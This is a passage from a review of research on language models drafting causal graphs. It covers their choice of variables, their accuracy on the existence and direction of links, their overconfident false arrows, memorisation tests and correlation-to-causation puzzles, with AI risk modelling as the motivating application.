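| Llama-3 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The two older open models missed most of the experts' variables. The GPT-5.4 models found nearly all of them, but also chose six or seven of the other 14. Their choosing a variable therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.7 to 1.9, which would raise the probability that it is one of the experts' from 50% to about 65%. That is better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024, but the tests differ too much to tell how much of the gain is progress. GPT-5.4's F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for simply choosing all 24 variables (precision 0.42, recall 1).

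Precision and recall were a poor guide to whether the chosen variables were good enough. Li and Wei ran the full analysis with each set of variables and checked whether it identified the same subgroups of patients as the experts' set. GPT-5.4's variables did so in 92 of 100 runs and GPT-5.4-nano's in only 42, although the two models had almost identical precision and recall. The two variables that mattered most were the patient's initial count of CD4 immune cells and any earlier antiretroviral treatment, and GPT-5.4 chose each of them in 92% of runs. The extra variables seem to have done little harm.

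Models can also suggest confounders that human researchers have missed. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the details of four published studies and asked each model to name three unmeasured confounders for each study. One study examined whether drug treatment affected the survival of Alzheimer's patients, but had not adjusted for the severity of the disease, which could affect both treatment and survival. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 all suggested severity, while ChatGPT-5 mini suggested diet, sleep and stress.

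Xiang and colleagues judged all the suggestions plausible, but had no expert list to compare them with, and some look doubtful. Gemini also proposed adherence to the Alzheimer's drugs, but adherence comes after the choice of treatment, so it cannot be a confounder. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, several models proposed a genetic predisposition to scarring, which would be a confounder only if the same genes, or something associated with them, also influenced smoking.

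An analyst can calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that it would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the smoking study, people who had ever smoked had 2.13 times the risk, which gives an E-value of 3.69. A confounder whose risk ratios with smoking and with the outcome were both below 3.69 could not explain the whole association, even if no one had thought of it. But the formula requires an observed effect, so it can't be applied to an AI-enabled attack that has never happened.

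### Working back from the intervention

Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, gave the language model a procedure for finding variables, rather than a list to sort or no guidance. They wanted to know how much time a San Francisco hospital could save through changes such as giving priority to scans that patients need before going home. The hospital had not yet made these changes, so there were no results to learn from. Their method, a version of g-computation, goes through a causal graph event by event and simulates when each event would have happened under the change. It needs a separate graph for every patient, far more than the hospital's experts could draw.

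The pipeline makes five calls to GPT-5-mini for each patient. In the first, the model reads the records, reasons about the course of the patient's stay and drafts a causal structure. The second call settles the events, and the third settles the arrows between them. The last two put the events and then the arrows into a machine-readable format, with further checks. The model must quote the records to support its output.

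The model starts with only the intervention and the outcome. It then works backwards from the events that the intervention would change directly and from the patient's discharge, listing the events it finds along the way. This is meant to find confounders. The prompts also tell the model to include mediators on these paths, because the time between neighbouring events is easier to predict than the time between distant ones. They discourage very large graphs, and the average graph had 14 events and 21 arrows. Working backwards should add an incidental laboratory result only if it leads to something that matters, whereas asking a yes-or-no question about the same result encourages the model to say yes. But Vossler and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so we don't know how much working backwards contributes.

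Five members of the hospital's improvement team, all of them among the paper's authors, checked 24 graphs, 12 for each of two interventions:

| | Early discharge planning | Priority for scans |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected events that the model identified | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| Other events that the model correctly left unmarked | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Precision of arrows | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| Recall of arrows | 80.2% | 86.0% |

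The first two rows give a likelihood ratio of about 25, compared with less than 2 in the tests above. But the question was easier, because the model had the patient's records and had to decide whether a particular change would directly affect a particular event. The checkers judged events that the model had already extracted, so the study hardly tested whether the model had left any out.

For 19 of the 24 graphs, the checkers' corrections made no difference to the estimated time saved, but the errors in the other five could be large. For the scans, the estimates from the model's graphs and the corrected graphs differed by an average of 8.1 hours across 12 patients. The estimates can have differed for at most five of those patients, so at least one must have changed by more than 19 hours. That is more than the estimated benefit of the whole intervention, which was 15.6 hours per patient screened.

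An analyst could work backward from the harm in an AI risk model in the same way. But GPT-5-mini could draw its events from patient records averaging about 16,000 words. Without such records, a language model would have to supply the events from general knowledge, as GPT-4o and o1 did for the statin graphs.

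## Drawing the arrows

Once an analyst has chosen the variables, they have to decide for each pair whether there is a causal link, which way it runs, and whether it is direct or passes through another variable in the graph. In the phishing graph, capability → break-in → harm ← defence, capability affects harm only through break-in, so there is no arrow between capability and harm. Language models are much better at judging the direction of a link than at judging whether it exists or is direct, and most of the mistakes in their graphs are arrows that should not be there.

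### Three ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model about one pair of variables at a time. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a graph of 11 variables takes 55 requests and a graph of 100 takes 4,950. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a breadth-first method that needs far fewer. The model first names the root causes, the variables that nothing else in the graph causes. It then lists the direct effects of each root, the direct effects of those effects, and so on. This takes at most one request per variable, plus one for the roots. The remaining option is to list all the variables and ask for the whole graph at once.

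*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The test graphs were the experts' Alzheimer's graph and Child, a network of 20 variables and 25 arrows for diagnosing heart disease in newborns. In the paper's version of whole-graph asking, the model drafts three complete graphs, a program picks the best two by simple rules, and the model merges these and edits the result. The scores are averages over five runs, except that SHD is averaged only over the runs that produced no loops.

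| Method | Requests (Alzheimer's) | F1 (Alzheimer's) | SHD (Alzheimer's) | F1 (Child) | SHD (Child) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | 55 | 0.59 | 17.8 | 0.22 | 111.7 |
| Breadth-first | up to 12 | 0.65 | 13.0 | 0.13 | 37.5 |
| Whole graph | 3 | 0.69 | 9.4 | 0.30 | 27.6 |

Asking about variables pair by pair produced far too many arrows on Child, with 134 in one run. The weakness of breadth-first asking is that each answer is final before the model has worked through the rest of the graph. In one run on the Alzheimer's graph, the model labeled every variable a root cause, which left no arrows. Nagesh and colleagues replaced that run with a repeat, so the table makes the breadth-first method look more reliable than it was.

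Asking for the whole graph at once did best on both graphs, but much of its advantage came from merging several drafts. A single whole-graph draft averaged 0.65 on the Alzheimer's graph, the same as the breadth-first method. Five runs per method are too few to be sure of the ranking, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Large graphs are difficult even when the model drafts the whole graph at once. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) gave several copies of a model different professional backgrounds, asked each for a complete graph, and kept the arrows that more than half of them drew. The results became much worse as the graphs grew. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) found a similar decline with newer models.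 Their merged whole-graph drafts had an F1 of 0.84 on an 8-variable network but only 0.25 on a 62-variable network about childhood pneumonia.

### Direction and existence

Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, tested separately whether a language model could tell that a causal link exists and which way it runs. They were combining the output of eight causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, and wanted a language model to settle disagreements between them. One prompt asked GPT-5 nano whether two variables had a plausible causal relationship. Another told it to assume they did and asked which was the cause. Guessing would be right about half the time on either question.

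| Network | Accuracy on direction | Accuracy on existence |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (causes of breathlessness) | 100% | 68.4% |
| Sports (football results) | 100% | 91.7% |
| SimSUM (respiratory disease) | 100% | 76.0% |
| Property (property investment) | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| Mean | 93.3% | 66.4% |

On every network, the model judged the direction of links better than their existence, and on Property its answers about existence were worse than guesses. But the existence questions were unusually hard, because Tench and Demeester asked them only about pairs that at least one algorithm, but not a majority, had linked. Some of the mistakes are also debatable. The Alarm network has no causal path from a kinked breathing tube to a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. The researchers point out that a kinked tube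 could plausibly contribute to a shunt by impairing ventilation.

The existence prompt also accepted indirect links, so the 66.4% does not show whether the model can tell a direct link from an indirect one. Kitson and Constantinou requested only direct links when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini for whole graphs of 26 networks. They merged 18 answers for each network. The merged graphs contained 60% of the reference arrows and pointed 96% of those the right way. Statistical algorithms working from 10,000 simulated records found 80% of the arrows but pointed only 77% of those the right way.

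The 96% covers only the true links that the models drew, which were probably the more obvious ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variable descriptions after receiving the reference graph, so the descriptions could also have given the models hints.

Of the false arrows in these drafts, 31% skipped a mediator, 30% joined variables that shared a common cause, and only 7% were true arrows drawn backwards. Most of them therefore joined variables that were related but not directly linked.

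### Why direction is easier

Whether a link is direct depends on what else is in the graph. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of smoking, which leads to respiratory disease by damaging the lungs. In a graph with only smoking and respiratory disease, an arrow from smoking to respiratory disease is correct. If the analyst adds lung damage, they should remove that arrow, because the influence now passes through the new variable. Smoking comes before respiratory disease in both graphs. A question that names only two variables can therefore have a definite answer about the direction of the link, but not about whether the link is direct.

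Vashishtha and colleagues prove that even a perfect expert who judges one pair of variables at a time can produce the wrong graph, although the order of the variables will always be right. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each causing the next. The expert will correctly say that every step influences all the later ones, and an analyst who turns each "yes" into an arrow will draw 45 arrows. Only the nine between consecutive steps belong in the graph, so the analyst's version has a precision of 0.2.

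Real models make mistakes, and when they are asked about two variables at a time, their answers often form loops. Vashishtha and colleagues got fewer loops and a more accurate order by asking about three variables at a time. Each pair comes up several times, with a different third variable each time, and a vote among the answers decides the result for that pair. With this method, the small models Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B produced better orders than GPT-4 did with pairwise questions.

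A correct order is enough to estimate an effect if the analyst has measured every common cause and adjusts for all the variables that come before the supposed cause. However, this requires data, which AI risk models usually lack. A risk modeller also needs to know which arrows to leave out, since each extra arrow enlarges a probability table.

### False arrows and stated confidence

The most detailed evidence on false arrows comes from Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on six reference graphs, which had between 7 and 186 variables. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked whether the first caused the second and requested a confidence figure from 0 to 100. They used five kinds of prompt: the variables' names alone, names with definitions, definitions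 with a request to reason step by step, five worked examples, and worked examples with reasoning. The total was about 2.5 million questions.

The models predicted too many arrows. Averaged across the prompts, recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. Changing the prompt mostly reduced either false arrows or missed arrows while increasing the other. The larger models had a higher average F1 than the smaller ones on five of the six graphs, but both groups averaged only 0.03 on the largest graph.

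Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs without an arrow from A to B by how the reference graph related them:

| Relation in the reference graph | Share for which models drew A → B | Share of those false arrows with stated confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect: A affects B through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Reversed: B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair without the arrow | 28.2% | 78.4% |

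Models were therefore more likely to draw a false arrow between variables that had some real connection, and were usually confident about it. False arrows were more common for indirect links than for "other" pairs on all six graphs, and more common for reversed links than for "other" pairs on five. The percentages are less general, because about 83% of the questions concerned one graph, Munin1. It models nerve and muscle tests, and its 186 variables all have names that look like codes. The "other" pairs were so numerous that they produced 89% of the false arrows, despite their lower rate.

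The prompts may have caused some of the mistakes on indirect links. They began with the question "does A cause B?" and mentioned direct causation only in the request for a confidence figure. They also did not list the other variables, so a model had no information about which mediators were in the graph. A "yes" about an indirect link could be a correct answer to the question as worded. The wording cannot explain the reversed arrows, though, because in a causal graph without loops, A and B cannot cause each other.

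Kumar and colleagues also tested four of the models on four of the graphs with a stricter question, where the model had to choose between A directly causing B, B directly causing A, and no direct link. This did not reliably help. On Munin1, Phi-4 still drew arrows between 13% of the unlinked pairs, and Llama-3.3-70B between 91%. Across the four graphs, Llama-3.3-70B found an average of 8% of the true arrows with the yes-or-no version of the same prompt and 80% with the three-way version. But the three-way version also added so many false arrows that the graphs were about four times as far from the references.

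Two of the four models, including Llama-3.3-70B, also failed to find any Munin1 arrow that ran from the second variable in the question to the first. Models may therefore be good at direction only when they can interpret the names and descriptions. An analyst can easily check for this by asking about each pair in both orders, as Tench and Demeester did.

### Agreement as a better signal

If models drew false arrows with low confidence, an analyst could remove the doubtful ones. Kumar and colleagues tested four possible signals of confidence: the confidence figure in the model's answer, the probability the model assigned internally to "yes" or "no", the share of prompts that produced the same answer, and the share of models that gave it. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless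 signal scores 0.5.

| Signal | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Internal probability | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Agreement between prompts | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Agreement between models | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The models tended to give higher confidence figures with wrong answers than with right ones. The prompts' wording may again be partly responsible. They asked how confident the model was that A directly caused B, but the researchers scored the figure as confidence in whichever answer the model gave. A model that correctly answered "No, 5%", meaning it was 5% confident that A directly caused B, would have been scored as very unsure of its answer. This ambiguity does not affect the false arrows in the earlier table, because the two readings are the same for a "yes" answer.

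Worked examples and reasoning made overconfidence worse. The models drew a false arrow with at least 80% confidence for 13.6% of the indirect links when given names alone, and for 55.2% with worked examples and reasoning. Three of the five examples were true causes, such as smoking and lung cancer. The other two were pairs of variables with no obvious connection, such as height and intelligence, so none of the examples showed a model how to reject an indirect or a reversed link.

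Agreement was a better signal than stated confidence. Both kinds of agreement had a higher AUROC on all six graphs, for smaller and larger models alike, which is about the strongest result six graphs can give. Kumar and colleagues report that the advantage was not statistically significant, but their test could hardly have found otherwise with so few graphs. The smallest possible p-value was 0.031, or 0.19 after correcting for six comparisons.

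Agreement between prompts is only a limited guide to which arrows are correct. A filter that kept only the arrows supported by at least four of the five prompts removed 45% of the larger models' arrows and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33. Two-thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong, and F1 hardly changed because the filter also removed some correct arrows.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may draw fewer false arrows.

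### Why false arrows outnumber true ones

A false-positive rate of 30% may sound tolerable, but causal graphs have many more places for a false arrow than for a true one. The Alzheimer's graph has 11 variables, and so 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs. Nineteen of these have an arrow and 91 do not. Suppose that a model finds 80% of the true arrows, which is more than most models managed in Kumar and colleagues' tests, and wrongly accepts 30% of the other pairs:

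true arrows drawn: 0.8 × 19 ≈ 15

false arrows drawn: 0.3 × 91 ≈ 27

Only about 36% of the arrows in the draft are correct. A pair chosen at random has only a 17% chance of having an arrow, and a "yes" from the model raises that to 36%, because the model accepts true arrows 2.7 times as often as false ones. For four out of five arrows to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 4%.

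The problem is worse in larger graphs. Munin1 has 273 arrows among 34,410 ordered pairs, so the same rates would give about 218 true arrows and 10,240 false ones, a precision of 2%. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 1.8%. Accuracy over all pairs would hide this problem, since a drafter who drew no arrows on the Alzheimer's graph would still be right about 91 of the 110 pairs, or 83%.

### What a wrong arrow does to the conclusion

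False, missing and reversed arrows harm an analysis in different ways. Nagesh and colleagues checked whether Alzheimer's graphs drafted by a language model could be used to work out how a patient's sex affects their score on a test of cognitive ability. In the reference graph, sex affects the score only through brain volume. Using that graph and simulated data on 100 patients, they estimated an effect of −0.57. Only three of the 15 drafted graphs also led to the conclusion that the effect was negative.

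The whole-graph method, which had the best F1, failed in all five runs because it omitted the arrow from sex to brain volume, one of 19 possible correct arrows. In four of them sex had no outgoing arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero, and someone checking for differences between the sexes would have found none. In three runs the final edit deleted the last arrows from sex, after the prompt had told the model to remove weakly justified links. The same edit slightly improved the average F1.

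A missing arrow can also create an effect where there is none, if it hides a confounder from the analyst.

An extra arrow does less damage when there are plenty of data. As the structural intervention distance shows, if the other arrows are right, it only makes the analyst adjust for something unnecessarily. In a risk model without data, nothing corrects the mistake. In the phishing example, a capable AI model raises the chance of harm from 5% to 20%, entirely by making a break-in more likely. Suppose the draft also has an arrow straight from capability to harm. An expert asked how much capability adds to the chance of harm might reasonably say 15 percentage points, which is the total effect. If the analyst treats this as a second, independent route, they count the same influence twice and get a 32% chance of harm with the AI model (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) instead of 20%.

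Reversed arrows were the rarest of these errors in Kitson and Constantinou's drafts, but they can do the most damage. A reversed arrow can make a mediator look like a confounder, as in the earlier example, where it cut an estimated effect from 0.6 to 0.2. It can also lead a policymaker to intervene on the effect and expect the cause to change.

Reviewers can see an extra or reversed arrow in the draft and question it, but they have to think of a missing one themselves. An overcrowded draft might therefore be a better starting point than a sparse one, like the saturated graph that Rodrigues and colleagues wanted their workshop participants to prune. But with 27 false arrows for every 15 true ones, reviewers would have to reject almost two-thirds of what the model drew, including many arrows it had given a confidence of 80% or more.

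## Whether the answers come from recall, association or causal reasoning

A language model can draw a correct causal arrow for at least three reasons. It may have memorised a graph that contains the arrow. Its training text may often have mentioned the two variables together, perhaps in sentences saying that one causes the other. Or it may infer how the first variable would affect the second from information about each. An analyst studying a common disease may not care which of these happened. An analyst studying an attack that has never occurred needs to know whether the model can make that inference, because there is no established graph to memorise and perhaps little factual writing to draw on.

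The three explanations predict different results when researchers change the task:

| Task | Recall of the graph | Association | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a graph newer than the model | Fails | Succeeds if people have written a lot about the subject | Succeeds if the model knows how the parts work |
| Replace the variables' names but describe what they are | Mostly fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
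| Replace the names with letters and state all the facts needed | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Judge an indirect link with the mediator listed | No arrow, if the published graph has none | False arrow | No arrow |

A model may use recall, association and causal reasoning for different arrows in one graph. The false arrows that models drew between indirectly linked variables look like the result of association, but a model that reasoned correctly about the total effect of one variable on another could also have drawn them.

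### Graphs that models have memorised

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised six networks from bnlearn, a public collection that researchers often use as a benchmark. They ran three tests. In the first, they gave the model a network's name and some of its variables and asked for the rest. In the second, they gave it the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and asked for the remaining arrows. In the third, they gave it the name and a fragment of the network and asked for everything else. They varied how much they revealed, from nothing to three-quarters. The table shows the F1 scores when they revealed the least:

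| Network | Variables, from the network's name | Arrows, from the name and all the variables | Arrows, from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Srivastava and colleagues treat the perfect scores in the middle column as strong evidence of memorisation, but these networks are easy to guess. Earthquake has five variables: a burglary, an earthquake, an alarm, and phone calls from two neighbours. Most people could draw its four arrows without having seen the network before.

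The other two columns are better evidence of memorisation. Nobody could work out from the word "Alarm" that a network has 37 particular variables for monitoring a patient, yet GPT-4 listed them all and reproduced a good share of the arrows between them. It had clearly memorised at least parts of some networks.

The individual scores are erratic, though. GPT-4 named all of Child's variables when given only the network's name, but its F1 fell to 0.11 when it was also given a quarter of the variables. For Asia, it scored 0.75 on the variables in the first test and 0.25 in the third, although it was given only the name both times. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a graph.

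Other researchers have found the same problem with well-known networks. Babakov and colleagues concluded after their own check that some of these networks are unusable for testing language models. Kumar and colleagues checked for it by asking each model to name a graph's variables from its source and subject. Five of the 72 combinations of model and graph looked suspicious, and all five involved a version of Asia. When they asked those five models for the arrows as well, the F1 scores ranged from 0.50 for Phi-4 to 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models also drew too many arrows on the five graphs they showed no sign of knowing, so memorisation does not explain the extra arrows.

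### Graphs newer than the model

To avoid memorised graphs, Srivastava and colleagues collected four that researchers had published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. They are the Alzheimer's graph, the two COVID-19 graphs, and one about bus delays in Sweden. On Asia, the breadth-first method had an F1 of 0.93. On the Alzheimer's graph it had 0.54, or 0.56 according to the paper's full results:

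| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Pair by pair | Breadth-first | Best statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | not run | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Memorisation explains only part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.54, because the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. Asia has only eight arrows, and most are common knowledge, such as smoking to lung cancer. The Alzheimer's graph has 19, including some between brain scan measurements, and even its makers disagreed about which arrows to draw. A fair test, which Srivastava and colleagues did not run, would compare an old graph with a new one that people who had seen neither found equally difficult.

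They ran their three memorisation tests on the new graphs. When GPT-4 was given a graph's name and all its variables, it scored zero on the arrows of all four graphs, however many other arrows they revealed. They consider this strong evidence that the new graphs are fairer tests, but accept that it does not rule out memorisation. The zeros are hard to reconcile with the other results, though. With the breadth-first prompt, the same model found almost half the arrows in the Alzheimer's graph. Even 19 arrows drawn at random would include about three correct ones.

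The most likely explanation for the zeros is the prompt's wording. The prompt named a dataset and requested its "remaining edges", so a model that did not recognise the name may have returned nothing usable. If so, the zeros show that GPT-4 did not recognise the graphs, but they do not measure how much it could have worked out about them. The scores for old and new graphs would also not be comparable, because GPT-4 could combine memory with guesswork on a graph it recognised.

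The training data of two later models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, could have included the new graphs. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were similar to the earlier model's, somewhat better on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the respiratory one. Training on a graph that appears in only a few papers may therefore give a model little advantage. Even a graph that is new to a model can contain older facts. GPT-4's training data from before 2021 could have included the fact that the brain shrinks with age, so its score of 0.54 could come from association, reasoning or both.

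### A newer model with no sign of memorisation

In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in GPT-5.2 and found none. In their system, the model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables and then revises it in light of statistical tests. They work for Causify AI, which is developing the system, so they had an interest in finding no memorisation.

The researchers first asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from each paper that introduced one of their test graphs, and it made up the endings. They then showed it the variables and asked for the source paper. It either couldn't identify the paper or named the wrong one. Both tests are indirect, because a model could fail to reproduce a paper's sentences and still have memorized its graph.

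Their next test used a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, which the published graph labels X1, X2 and so on. When the researchers removed the descriptions and left only those labels, F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. The model had therefore not memorised which numbered variable affects which. But this result does not show whether the model used association or reasoning, since an engineer who had only the labels could not work out the graph either.

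For the other graphs, KaPatel and colleagues replaced the names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the name of the dataset. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on a graph of six weather and ecosystem variables. On the graphs about computer systems, it was as high as 0.88 and fell noticeably for only one system. These results are good evidence against recall of the published graphs. Association would also explain them, because the reworded descriptions still refer to the same things, such as sunlight. The scores include the corrections made with data, so they don't measure only what the model knew.

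This result is consistent with Srivastava and colleagues' findings, because GPT-4 had memorised famous teaching examples, while GPT-5.2 apparently had not memorised some obscure graphs. An analyst modelling a new AI risk is closer to the second situation, so whether the language model reasons or only associates matters more than whether it has memorised the answer.

### Causal parrots

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperformed the best statistical methods on several public datasets of causes and effects. But when they showed GPT-4 part of the table for one of these datasets, it could reproduce 61% of the rest, so it may have recalled some of its answers.

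Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Causal Parrots* that every correct causal answer a language model gives comes from reciting conclusions in its training text, without any causal reasoning. Their example is altitude and temperature. A scientist can measure both in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature, although measurements cannot settle a causal question without further assumptions. A language model can get the same conclusion from an encyclopedia article, where somebody else has already drawn it. A model that learns which statements tend to go together can therefore answer causal questions correctly, but it will also repeat false conclusions.

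They accepted that much of this conjecture was practically impossible to verify, so they tested how well models answered causal questions. One set had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, while always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, along with all six questions about chains of imaginary things with names such as "Quab" and "Blaong".

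Zečević and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training data may have included the chain questions, because they had already published an earlier version. That is possible, but it also shows a weakness in the conjecture, because if nobody outside the company knows what a model was trained on, a sceptic can attribute any correct answer to text that might have been in the training data.

### Counting causal sentences

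Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using two small models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose public training data they could search for causal statements. In OLMo's training data, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. They grouped causal relations by how often the data stated them and compared the models' scores across the groups. For OLMo, the correlation between frequency and F1 was 0.80 on a set of expert graphs.

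That correlation could be misleading, because people may write most often about the causes that are easiest to recognise. Feng and colleagues therefore invented 100 causal relations between things that do not exist, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They stated each relation 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times in training documents, then trained OLMo further on those documents. The more often a statement appeared, the more accurately the model answered questions about it. When they added statements that reversed or denied the relation, the model's confidence in it fell.

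This shows that repetition can produce a causal answer, but not that it is the only source, because invented things have no mechanism for a model to work out. Another of Feng and colleagues' experiments suggests that models also use other information. They asked models whether one thing causes another after describing circumstances that made this more or less likely. For example, rain may flood a city with poor drainage but not one with good drainage. On one set of questions, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 69% without any description, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one. A model that only repeated the most common sentence would have kept answering "yes". GPT-4o had written the descriptions itself, but thirteen human annotators largely agreed with it about their effect.

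A model's sensitivity to phrasing fits association better than causal reasoning. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that models recognise causal relations better in texts with explicit causal words, and that changing the word order affects their answers.

### Replacing words with letters

A more direct test for association removes the familiar words from a question but keeps everything needed to answer it. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) does this with CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that state the causal relations and probabilities. It replaces words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2. A model that calculates from the stated figures should do equally well on both versions.

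Without familiar words, the average accuracy of five small models on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing would score about 50%. Nine larger open-weight models lost an average of 6.7 points, and those from 2025 and 2026 did no better than the older ones. The five small models lost the most on subjects with well-known causal links, with drops of 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking. On stories about water, they did better without the familiar words. Answering by association would produce this pattern, because familiar words would help most where the model already favors a particular answer.

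Some of Yu and Zhou's other evidence is weaker. They argue that letters do not make questions harder in general, because accuracy did not fall on questions that required only observed probabilities. But the small models had scored only 51% on those questions to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The largest drops, averaging 30 and 18 points in the nine larger models, came from two other benchmarks of everyday reasoning, in which Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. This removes the information needed to answer as well as the familiar words, so a person could not say what would have happened had X1 landed on X2 either.

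The study's main limitation is that the larger models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It therefore shows what a model relies on when it cannot work through a problem. An analyst who asks a model for only a "yes" or "no" on hundreds of pairs of variables creates much the same conditions.

### Deducing causes from correlations

The strictest tests use letters for the variables from the start. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 such puzzles. They generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, worked out which variables would be correlated in each, and grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations. Each puzzle lists the correlations for one group and makes a causal claim. The language model must judge whether the claim has to be true,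 meaning that it holds in every graph in the group.

Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no other variables, only one graph fits:

A → C ← B

The claim that A causes C is therefore valid. Now suppose that A and B are correlated but are unrelated once C is known. Three graphs fit this pattern, as in the example from Joffe and colleagues. A may cause C, which causes B; B may cause C, which causes A; or C may cause both A and B. The claim that A causes C is then invalid because it is false in two of the three graphs. Knowing facts about the world doesn't help with these puzzles because the letters don't stand for anything.

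All 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested scored close to chance. Training on the puzzles helped, but the trained models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the claims, because they had learned the puzzles' surface form. However, the models were from 2023 or earlier, and the result no longer describes what models can do.

The first improvements came from better prompts. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split each puzzle into steps from the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery algorithm. It starts by linking every pair of variables, removes the links that the correlations rule out, and then works out which remaining links must point a particular way. Following these steps one at a time improved the results of all five models tested, and the gains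 held when the variables were renamed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) then used similar stages with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

By 2026, models could solve most of the puzzles. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions based on the PC algorithm and compared two ways of answering. In one, the model reasoned in ordinary prose before answering. In the other, it first filled in a form listing which variables were linked, which links had a definite direction and which could point either way, then used the form to check the claim.

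| Model | F1 with prose reasoning | F1 after writing out the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (average of three runs) | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The extra step alone does not explain the gain. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote its intermediate analysis in prose, it did worse than when it answered in one step. On one puzzle, it reasoned for 47,000 characters, wrongly ruled out a link and gave the wrong answer, but it answered correctly after writing out the graph.

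Renaming the variables made little difference, although Jin and colleagues' trained models had failed on renamed puzzles. In single runs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original puzzles and 72.3 on the renamed ones when it reasoned in prose, and 86.4 and 82.8 when it wrote out the graph. Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so the models may have seen some of the answers, but another experiment makes memory an unlikely explanation. When Sun and colleagues hid the original puzzle and replaced the model's graph with one that reversed the answer, the model switched to the new answer 90% of the time. When the model built the graph itself, its mistakes came mostly from that step, and giving it the correct graph removed most of them.

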